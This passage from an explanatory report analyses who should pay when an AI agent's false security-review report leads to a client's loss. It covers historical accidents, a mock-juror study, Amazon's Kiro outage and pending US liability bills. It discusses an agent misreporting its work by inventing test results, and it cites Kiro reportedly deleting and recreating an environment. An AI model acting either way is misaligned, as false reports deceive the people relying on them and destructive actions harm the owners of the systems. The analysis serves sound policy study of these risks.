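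Higher prices and withdrawn products can also make people less safe. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that liability expenses for small aircraft rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and attributes a 90% fall in sales of new planes to this increase. Owners kept flying older planes, and the paper estimates that this raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers also turned to homebuilt planes, which have higher accident and fatality rates.

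An ageing fleet is less of a concern for agents that run on the developer's servers, because the developer can replace an old version for everyone. Homebuilt planes are a closer parallel, because if liability made commercial agents expensive, some operators would run open-weight models themselves. These models' reports would not necessarily be worse, since open-weight models scored within the range of commercial ones in OverclaimBench. But the client might have no developer it could realistically sue.

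The likely price increase depends on the rule. Under strict liability, a developer that adds the check in the $600,000 case still expects to pay $60 in damages per review. It might raise its price by about $62, which is small compared with the consultancy's $20,000 fee. If it spread the cost over all its customers and only 1 job in 200 carried the risk, the increase would be 31 cents a job, but customers with low-risk jobs, such as renaming photographs, would be paying part of the consultancies' insurance.

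Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care by adding the check would owe nothing for the remaining losses. Its costs would rise by only $2, apart from legal expenses and court errors. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior, another law professor, argues in the same article that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, while businesses whose choices contribute to the harm should bear a share.

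### Who gets the blame after an accident

A developer's incentives also depend on whom investigators, journalists and jurors tend to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that they often blame the nearest human operator for the failure of a system that person had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

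One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so operators inferred it from the level in another tank. This misled them into shutting off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, although investigators also criticised the control room's design and the plant's management.

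Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. The pilots then raised the nose when they should have lowered it. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but this plane's had not yet been replaced.

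The operators in both accidents made serious errors, so it was fair to give them some of the blame, but Elish's evidence shows that early news coverage put too little weight on the design. Elish states that the article is about public perceptions, not legal liability, and it does not measure whether any manufacturer spent less on safety because operators were blamed. Courts also do not always blame the operator alone. The jury in *Benavides*, for example, held Tesla partly liable.

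#### The Therac-25 radiation machine

Elish treats the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, as a counterexample because the blame fell on its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). The case is also the closest historical parallel to a false completion report. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a treatment at a Texas cancer centre in March 1986. The operator had typed the wrong treatment mode and quickly corrected it. The screen showed that the beam was ready, but when she turned it on, the machine stopped and displayed the unexplained message "Malfunction 54".

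According to the display, the machine had delivered 6 of the 202 units of radiation the operator had requested. She was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient had in fact received an overdose, and he died of complications five months later. Simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in a small area, compared with the intended 180 rads.

Three weeks later, the same fault killed another patient at the centre. The hospital's physicist and the operator then found they could reproduce it by editing the treatment data very quickly. AECL's engineers had earlier failed to find the fault and had reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. AECL had also told a hospital in Washington state that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused another patient's injury. The company was therefore denying the overdoses rather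 than admitting them and blaming the operator.

An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software error but also had independent protective circuits, so when the error occurred, the machine blew fuses and did not turn on the beam. This supports holding manufacturers responsible for safeguards that do not depend on the faulty component. A count taken from the agent's log would be a similar safeguard.

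The case also shows why operators need a reason to investigate. Leveson and Turner conclude that users found the problems and forced AECL to respond. They suggest that manufacturers have more incentive to satisfy customers than to satisfy government agencies, which supports the argument that markets can improve safety. But they add that users can find problems and force a response only if they have the necessary information. Staff at the Washington hospital had ruled out an overdose partly because AECL had claimed a huge improvement in safety and told them it knew of no similar injuries.

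Elish gives two reasons why the operators escaped blame. Investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became widely known, and the operators had almost no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. The consultancy in the audit example could make a similar argument only if it had no usable transcript.

#### Mock jurors and the agent's share of the blame

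In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in invented cases, including one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

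In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame went to the user, the victim or both, rather than all of it going to the company. Part of this could be because people scaled up all the remaining shares in proportion. When the researchers counted only increases beyond that, the figure fell to 27%.

One participant initially assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. After the explanation, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell even though its AI could no longer be assigned any blame. In a $600,000 case where each defendant owes only its own share, that change would save the company $60,000.

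The experiment shows that people do not automatically treat an AI system's fault as the company's, but it does not measure how often this would happen in court, where jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. Every participant got the explanation before answering again, so there was no comparison group to show how many would have changed their answers anyway. If the effect is real, laws such as California's AB 316 may not prevent it, because they do not specify where jurors should assign the AI's share of the blame.

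#### Amazon's Kiro outage

Amazon's explanation of a December 2025 outage shows how a developer can describe an agent's failure as a user's mistake. In February 2026, Reuters summarised a Financial Times report that Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour interruption after engineers let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent had reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

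Amazon said the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one cost-management service in one of its 39 regions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It also denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage. The Decoder quotes an unnamed senior employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Gizmodo conceded that a person could have made the same error, but pointed out that an AI agent made this one.

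Both explanations could be correct, since someone may have given the agent too much access and the agent may then have made a bad choice. The public accounts do not include the logs needed to weigh the two causes. Nobody alleged that Kiro had falsely reported its work, so the case is relevant to how companies assign blame but not to how often agents misreport.

The outage also does not show that blaming users weakens safety. Amazon built and ran Kiro, so it bore the cost of the interruption whichever explanation was right. It responded with new safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. A developer that sells its agent to other businesses could also blame users, and leave its customers to pay for the outage and the extra reviewers.

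## Proposed rules for dividing responsibility

In the audit example, the developer can avoid liability for most of the $600,000 loss if the court treats its agent as a service or the loss as purely financial. Its contract with the consultancy may then shift whatever it still owes to the consultancy. Several proposals would remove one or more of these obstacles to making the developer pay, while others would protect the developer or the operator. The main questions for each proposal are who would end up paying the client and whether the two companies would take more care as a result.

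### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. It defines an AI system as a product and includes "financial or reputational injury" in its definition of harm. A claimant would therefore not have to argue that an agent is a product or that a database is property.

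A developer could be liable on four grounds:

- **Careless design.** The claimant must normally prove that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative design, such as the printed count of opened files. There is an exception for a "manifestly unreasonable" design, which the bill leaves undefined, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out.
- **Careless failure to warn.** The requirements largely match existing law, including the exception for obvious dangers.
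- **Breach of an express warranty.** This covers a factual claim or promise about the product that turns out to be false, whether or not the developer was careless. It would help the client if the developer had advertised its agent's reports as verified.
- **Strict liability for a dangerous defect.** The developer is liable even if it took all possible care, and even if someone misused the product in a foreseeable way.

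The bill's definition of "design" includes unexpected behaviours that appear in a product, so a developer could not defend against a design claim by saying that it never intended its agent to invent test results. The strict liability claim is harder to assess because the bill does not explain how a court should decide whether a product is defective. If courts required proof of an alternative design for this claim too, it would add little in a case like this one. Otherwise, claimants would have little reason to allege careless design.

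#### The inference of defect

In a design case, the bill would let a court infer a defect on nearly the same terms as the malfunction doctrine in state law. The wording causes a problem for the client because "the incident that harmed the claimant" must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect. If that incident is the break-in, the inference probably fails, since intruders usually succeed through flaws in the software they attack, not through a defective review. The inference is much more plausible if the incident is the false report, but the client would have to persuade the court to read the bill that way and would still have to connect the report to the loss.

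The time limit is more helpful to claimants, who have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. A client misled by forged tests might not learn the cause until long after the break-in. But the bill does not require anyone to keep transcripts, so the evidence could disappear well before the deadline.

#### When the consultancy would pay

Under the bill, a business that uses an AI system is a deployer. It is liable in the same way as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. The consultancy did neither. It used the agent for reviews, as the developer intended, and carelessly accepted the result. If the consultancy asks to be dismissed from the federal action, the court must dismiss it, provided the developer is in the case, solvent and within the court's jurisdiction.

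The consultancy would be liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This partly answers Axios's question about who should pay when a business builds an agent on an open model and the agent harms another company. Anyone who designs or codes the system counts as a developer, so both the model's maker and the agent's builder could be defendants. A consultancy that ran an agent from an untraceable developer would risk paying for everything, so it would have good reason to buy from a company that can pay.

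The client could presumably still sue the consultancy for breach of contract, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. The bill does not specify whether a developer could reduce its share by arguing that the consultancy was careless. In the earlier example, the developer owed $360,000 under a 60–40 split in which each company paid only its own share. If the bill did not allow that split, the developer would owe the whole $600,000.

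#### Limits on contract terms

A developer could not enforce a contract term that waives a deployer's rights or "unreasonably limits liability" for harm from its product. A court would have to decide what is unreasonable, but a $2,400 cap on a $600,000 loss looks vulnerable. A clause making the consultancy reimburse the developer might fail for the same reason, although the bill does not mention such clauses.

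The ban also applies to a deployer's own terms if they are "relevant to a covered product". If a court decided that an ordinary consulting contract fits that description, the consultancy's $20,000 cap on its liability to the client could fail too. The $25 transcript search described earlier could then be worth paying for. With the cap, the consultancy's expected liability is $10 a job, and the search would save it only about $7, compared with up to $219 without the cap.

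#### Whether a company can sue

A client that is a company may be unable to use any of these provisions. The section that creates the right to sue names the US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The bill defines "person" to include companies but does not define "individual", and the US Supreme Court held in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012) that "individual" in another statute meant only a human being.

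A court could still read the bill more broadly. Its findings mention harm to businesses, the section on developers is headed "harm to business or consumer", and a Senate Judiciary Committee summary refers to suits by "private actors". But the list of claimants is the provision that grants the right to sue, so a sole trader who had bought the security review would have a much better claim than a company with the same loss.

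If Congress corrected this, the bill would give the developer a strong reason to add the $2 check. Its effect on the consultancy would depend mostly on whether the $20,000 cap still applied.

### The draft CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

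The client looks like a third party, since it never dealt with the developer. The consultancy probably isn't one, because it bought the agent, so it might still have to rely on its contract for its own losses. It is unclear whether the draft covers purely financial loss, and this matters more to the client than the rule on reasonable care. If the draft covers only property damage, the client would again depend on a court treating its data as property.

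The scope of the losses a developer is liable for would also affect whether it retrains the model. In the earlier example, retraining cost $100 a job and avoided $150 of expected loss. A developer liable for the full $600,000 would retrain. If it were liable for only the $100,000, retraining would save it $25 a job, less than the $100 cost, so it would not retrain. The $2 check would be worth adding in both cases.

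Liability without carelessness would give developers more reason to improve training than negligence does. Under negligence, the client must identify the change the developer should have made and show that it would have worked, but the evidence on retraining is too mixed to show this. Under the rule reported for the CLAIM Act, the developer would pay for the harm anyway, so it would have a reason to look for improvements even if no claimant could prove they would work. The drawback is that operators may check less when someone else pays, as De Chiara and colleagues found in their model. The consultancy's contract with the client would limit this effect unless a low liability cap made the contract claim almost worthless.

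### Bills on hacking and catastrophic harm

Hawley has also introduced a bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. It would make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as making companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

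The agent in the audit example failed to look for a flaw that an intruder later used, but it did not hack anything itself. If the intruder had used a different AI agent for the break-in, the bill might apply to that agent's developer, but still not to the company whose agent wrote the false review.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published two model bills for lawmakers to adopt. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for disasters that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or that significantly disrupt critical infrastructure, whether in one event or over 12 months.

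Even if the destroyed database counts as property, losses of $100,000 each would have to occur 10,000 times in a year to reach $1 billion. At the assumed rate of one loss in 2,000 jobs, that would take 20 million security reviews.

The Future of Life Institute's other proposal, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), is more useful to the client. It would classify these models as products under state law and void contracts that shift their developers' liability to other businesses. Several companies could be liable together, with shares based on what each contributed to the harm. The developer therefore could not use an indemnity to make the consultancy pay the developer's share.

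This second bill applies only to general-purpose models trained with about 10²⁶ calculations and capable of causing death, serious injury or disruption of critical infrastructure. It would not help a client misled by a smaller model. It also builds on existing state law, so the economic loss rule would presumably still apply.

### Protecting the user or the developer

Pearson (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, argues for a "negligence shield" for people who use AI, because the models are too complex and unpredictable for existing rules to work well. This proposal is nearly the opposite of the RISE Act, which would protect the developer and leave the professional liable.

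If the shield covered the consultancy, the client could not sue it for carelessly accepting the report. The loss would shift to the developer only if the client had a valid claim against it. If the economic loss rule blocked that claim, the client would have only its contract claim. With that claim capped at $20,000, the client would bear the other $580,000. The shield makes more sense for someone using an agent to organise photographs than for a firm that charges clients to find security flaws.

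Other drafts would impose a general duty of care. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want a bill that would impose such a duty on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, but Barnes & Thornburg notes that many state laws might survive her draft.

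A duty of care resembles the negligence claim the client already has, so it would add little unless it covered financial loss. The override could leave the client worse off by displacing California's AB 316, which prevents either company from using the agent's autonomy as a defense. The client could lose far more if the override also displaced ordinary state tort law.

### Insurance and no-fault compensation

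Insurance can pay the client without changing who is legally responsible. The consultancy could buy professional liability cover, which would pay if the consultancy were liable for a bad review. The client could instead insure itself against intrusions and be paid without proving that anyone was at fault. Its insurer could then try to recover the money from the consultancy or the developer.

An insurer sets its premium by adding its costs and profit to the claims it expects. Suppose the consultancy is liable for the full $600,000 and the insurer adds 50%. Without the developer's check, the expected loss per review is $300 and the premium is $450. With the check, these fall to $60 and $90. A consultancy that runs 100 reviews a year would save $36,000, which gives it a reason to demand the check even if it has never caught a false report.

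This works only if the insurer can tell which agents are safer. It could require searchable transcripts, and it could test agents on files with planted flaws, which few consultancies could afford to do alone. If it charged every consultancy the same premium, the discount would disappear, and insured firms might check less because they no longer bore the loss.

The risk of false reports is also hard to pool. A faulty model update could cause thousands of consultancies to deliver false reviews in the same month, whereas one engineer's mistakes do not affect other firms' reviews. An insurer would have to hold reserves for simultaneous claims, limit its cover or exclude AI-generated work. The usual fraud exclusion should not apply, because the consultancy did not know the tests were forged.

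A no-fault scheme would pay victims from a common fund. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares this "net" with the "stick" of tort liability and the "carrot" of immunity in return for safeguards such as outside audits. In one of its examples, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission. Nobody would hire a lawyer over that sum, so a quick claims process could be the only realistic remedy. This argument is weaker for a $600,000 loss, which would justify the cost of a lawsuit.

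A levy on developers could pay for the fund, as a tax on vaccine doses pays for the US vaccine injury programme. If only 1 job in 200 carries the risk in the audit example, the average expected loss is $1.50 a job, and a levy slightly above that would cover claims and administration. But a flat levy gives the developer no reason to add the check, since it would pay the same either way. A levy based on each developer's record would restore the incentive, though the fund would need reliable data on false reports.

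A client claiming from the fund would still need a transcript to prove causation, though it would no longer have to show that anyone was careless. Existing schemes mostly compensate people for injuries. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme, the best known, does not pay for damaged property. Extending such a scheme to lost business would make it much more expensive and bring back the fear of unlimited claims that underlies the economic loss rule.

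### The administration's position and its critics

The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new rules. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, has made a similar argument.

The administration's policy framework is less favourable to claimants. According to The Fulcrum's summary, it recommends that Congress avoid open-ended liability and that developers not be held responsible when third parties misuse their tools. In the audit example, a developer would probably describe the consultancy's failure to check the report as misuse, although the case is not clearly one of misuse because the agent wrote the false report during ordinary work. The objection to open-ended liability also resembles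 the courts' reason for refusing to compensate financial loss. A preference for lawsuits does little to help the client while those obstacles remain.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". That is too pessimistic for the audit example, because the consultancy has plainly broken its contract, but the developer may well not be liable.

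Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate subcommittee that the common law is flexible enough to cover AI, according to Roll Call. He also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. These positions are compatible because courts can adapt negligence rules but, without legislation, are much less likely to replace them with strict liability.

Herbosch thinks tort law needs targeted changes rather than an overhaul. He compares the difficulty of proving what an AI agent caused with medical malpractice, where a patient might not have recovered even with good treatment. Some states award such patients damages for the lost chance. That rule would award about $299,000 instead of nothing to a client who had a 49.9% chance of avoiding the break-in. The change would be small, but it would give the developer a reason to care about losses it probably did not cause.

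Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) opposes broader liability, arguing that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. At the Senate hearing, several Republicans warned against falling behind China. These objections are stronger against liability for every harm than against a rule that leads to a $2 check.

National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) raises the concern that the AI LEAD Act would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law even if the harm happened earlier, which may be unfair to developers and invite a constitutional challenge. Covering earlier harm also does little for safety, because a developer cannot add a check to work its agent has already finished. Applying the rule only to new work would keep almost all of the incentive to add checks.

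### Status in December 2026

None of these proposals is law. The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025, and PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it there in mid-2026. It appears not to have moved since. The AI LEAD Act, the Hawley–Murphy bill and the RISE Act will all lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless they pass first. Durbin is retiring then, so someone else would have to lead any new version of the AI LEAD Act.

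The CLAIM Act and Blackburn's proposal were released as discussion drafts, and the Senate negotiators' text was also a draft. A member of Congress must formally introduce a draft before either chamber can vote on it. The institute's model bills have no force unless a legislature adopts them.

The table compares the proposals' likely effects in the audit example.

| Proposal | Who pays first | What the claimant must prove | Financial loss covered? | Developer's care | Operator's care |
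|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developer, if solvent and within the court's reach | One of the four grounds, and causation | Yes, but perhaps only for individuals | Stronger | Weaker if its liability cap survives |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developer | Harm caused by the agent, but not carelessness | Unclear | Stronger, possibly including better training | Weaker if its liability cap is low |
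| Hawley–Murphy bill | Nobody, for a false report | Hacking by an agent | Not for a false report | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Model bill on catastrophic harm | Nobody, below the thresholds | Catastrophic harm caused by the model | No | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Model bill on AI as a product | Developer and operator, by contribution | A defect, and causation | Only where state law allows | Stronger, because contracts cannot shift the loss | Largely unchanged |
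| RISE Act | Operator, if a licensed professional | The professional's carelessness | Only where state law allows | Better disclosure, but less reason to fix faults | Stronger |
| Negligence shield for users | Developer, if the client has a valid claim | A defect or the developer's carelessness | Only where state law allows | Stronger if the client can sue | Weaker |
| Operator's liability insurance | Operator's insurer | The operator's liability | Usually, up to the policy limit | Stronger if premiums reward safer agents | Stronger if premiums reward checking |
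| No-fault fund | The fund | A covered loss caused by the agent | Only if the scheme includes it | Stronger only if the levy reflects its record | Weaker, unless the fund requires checks |
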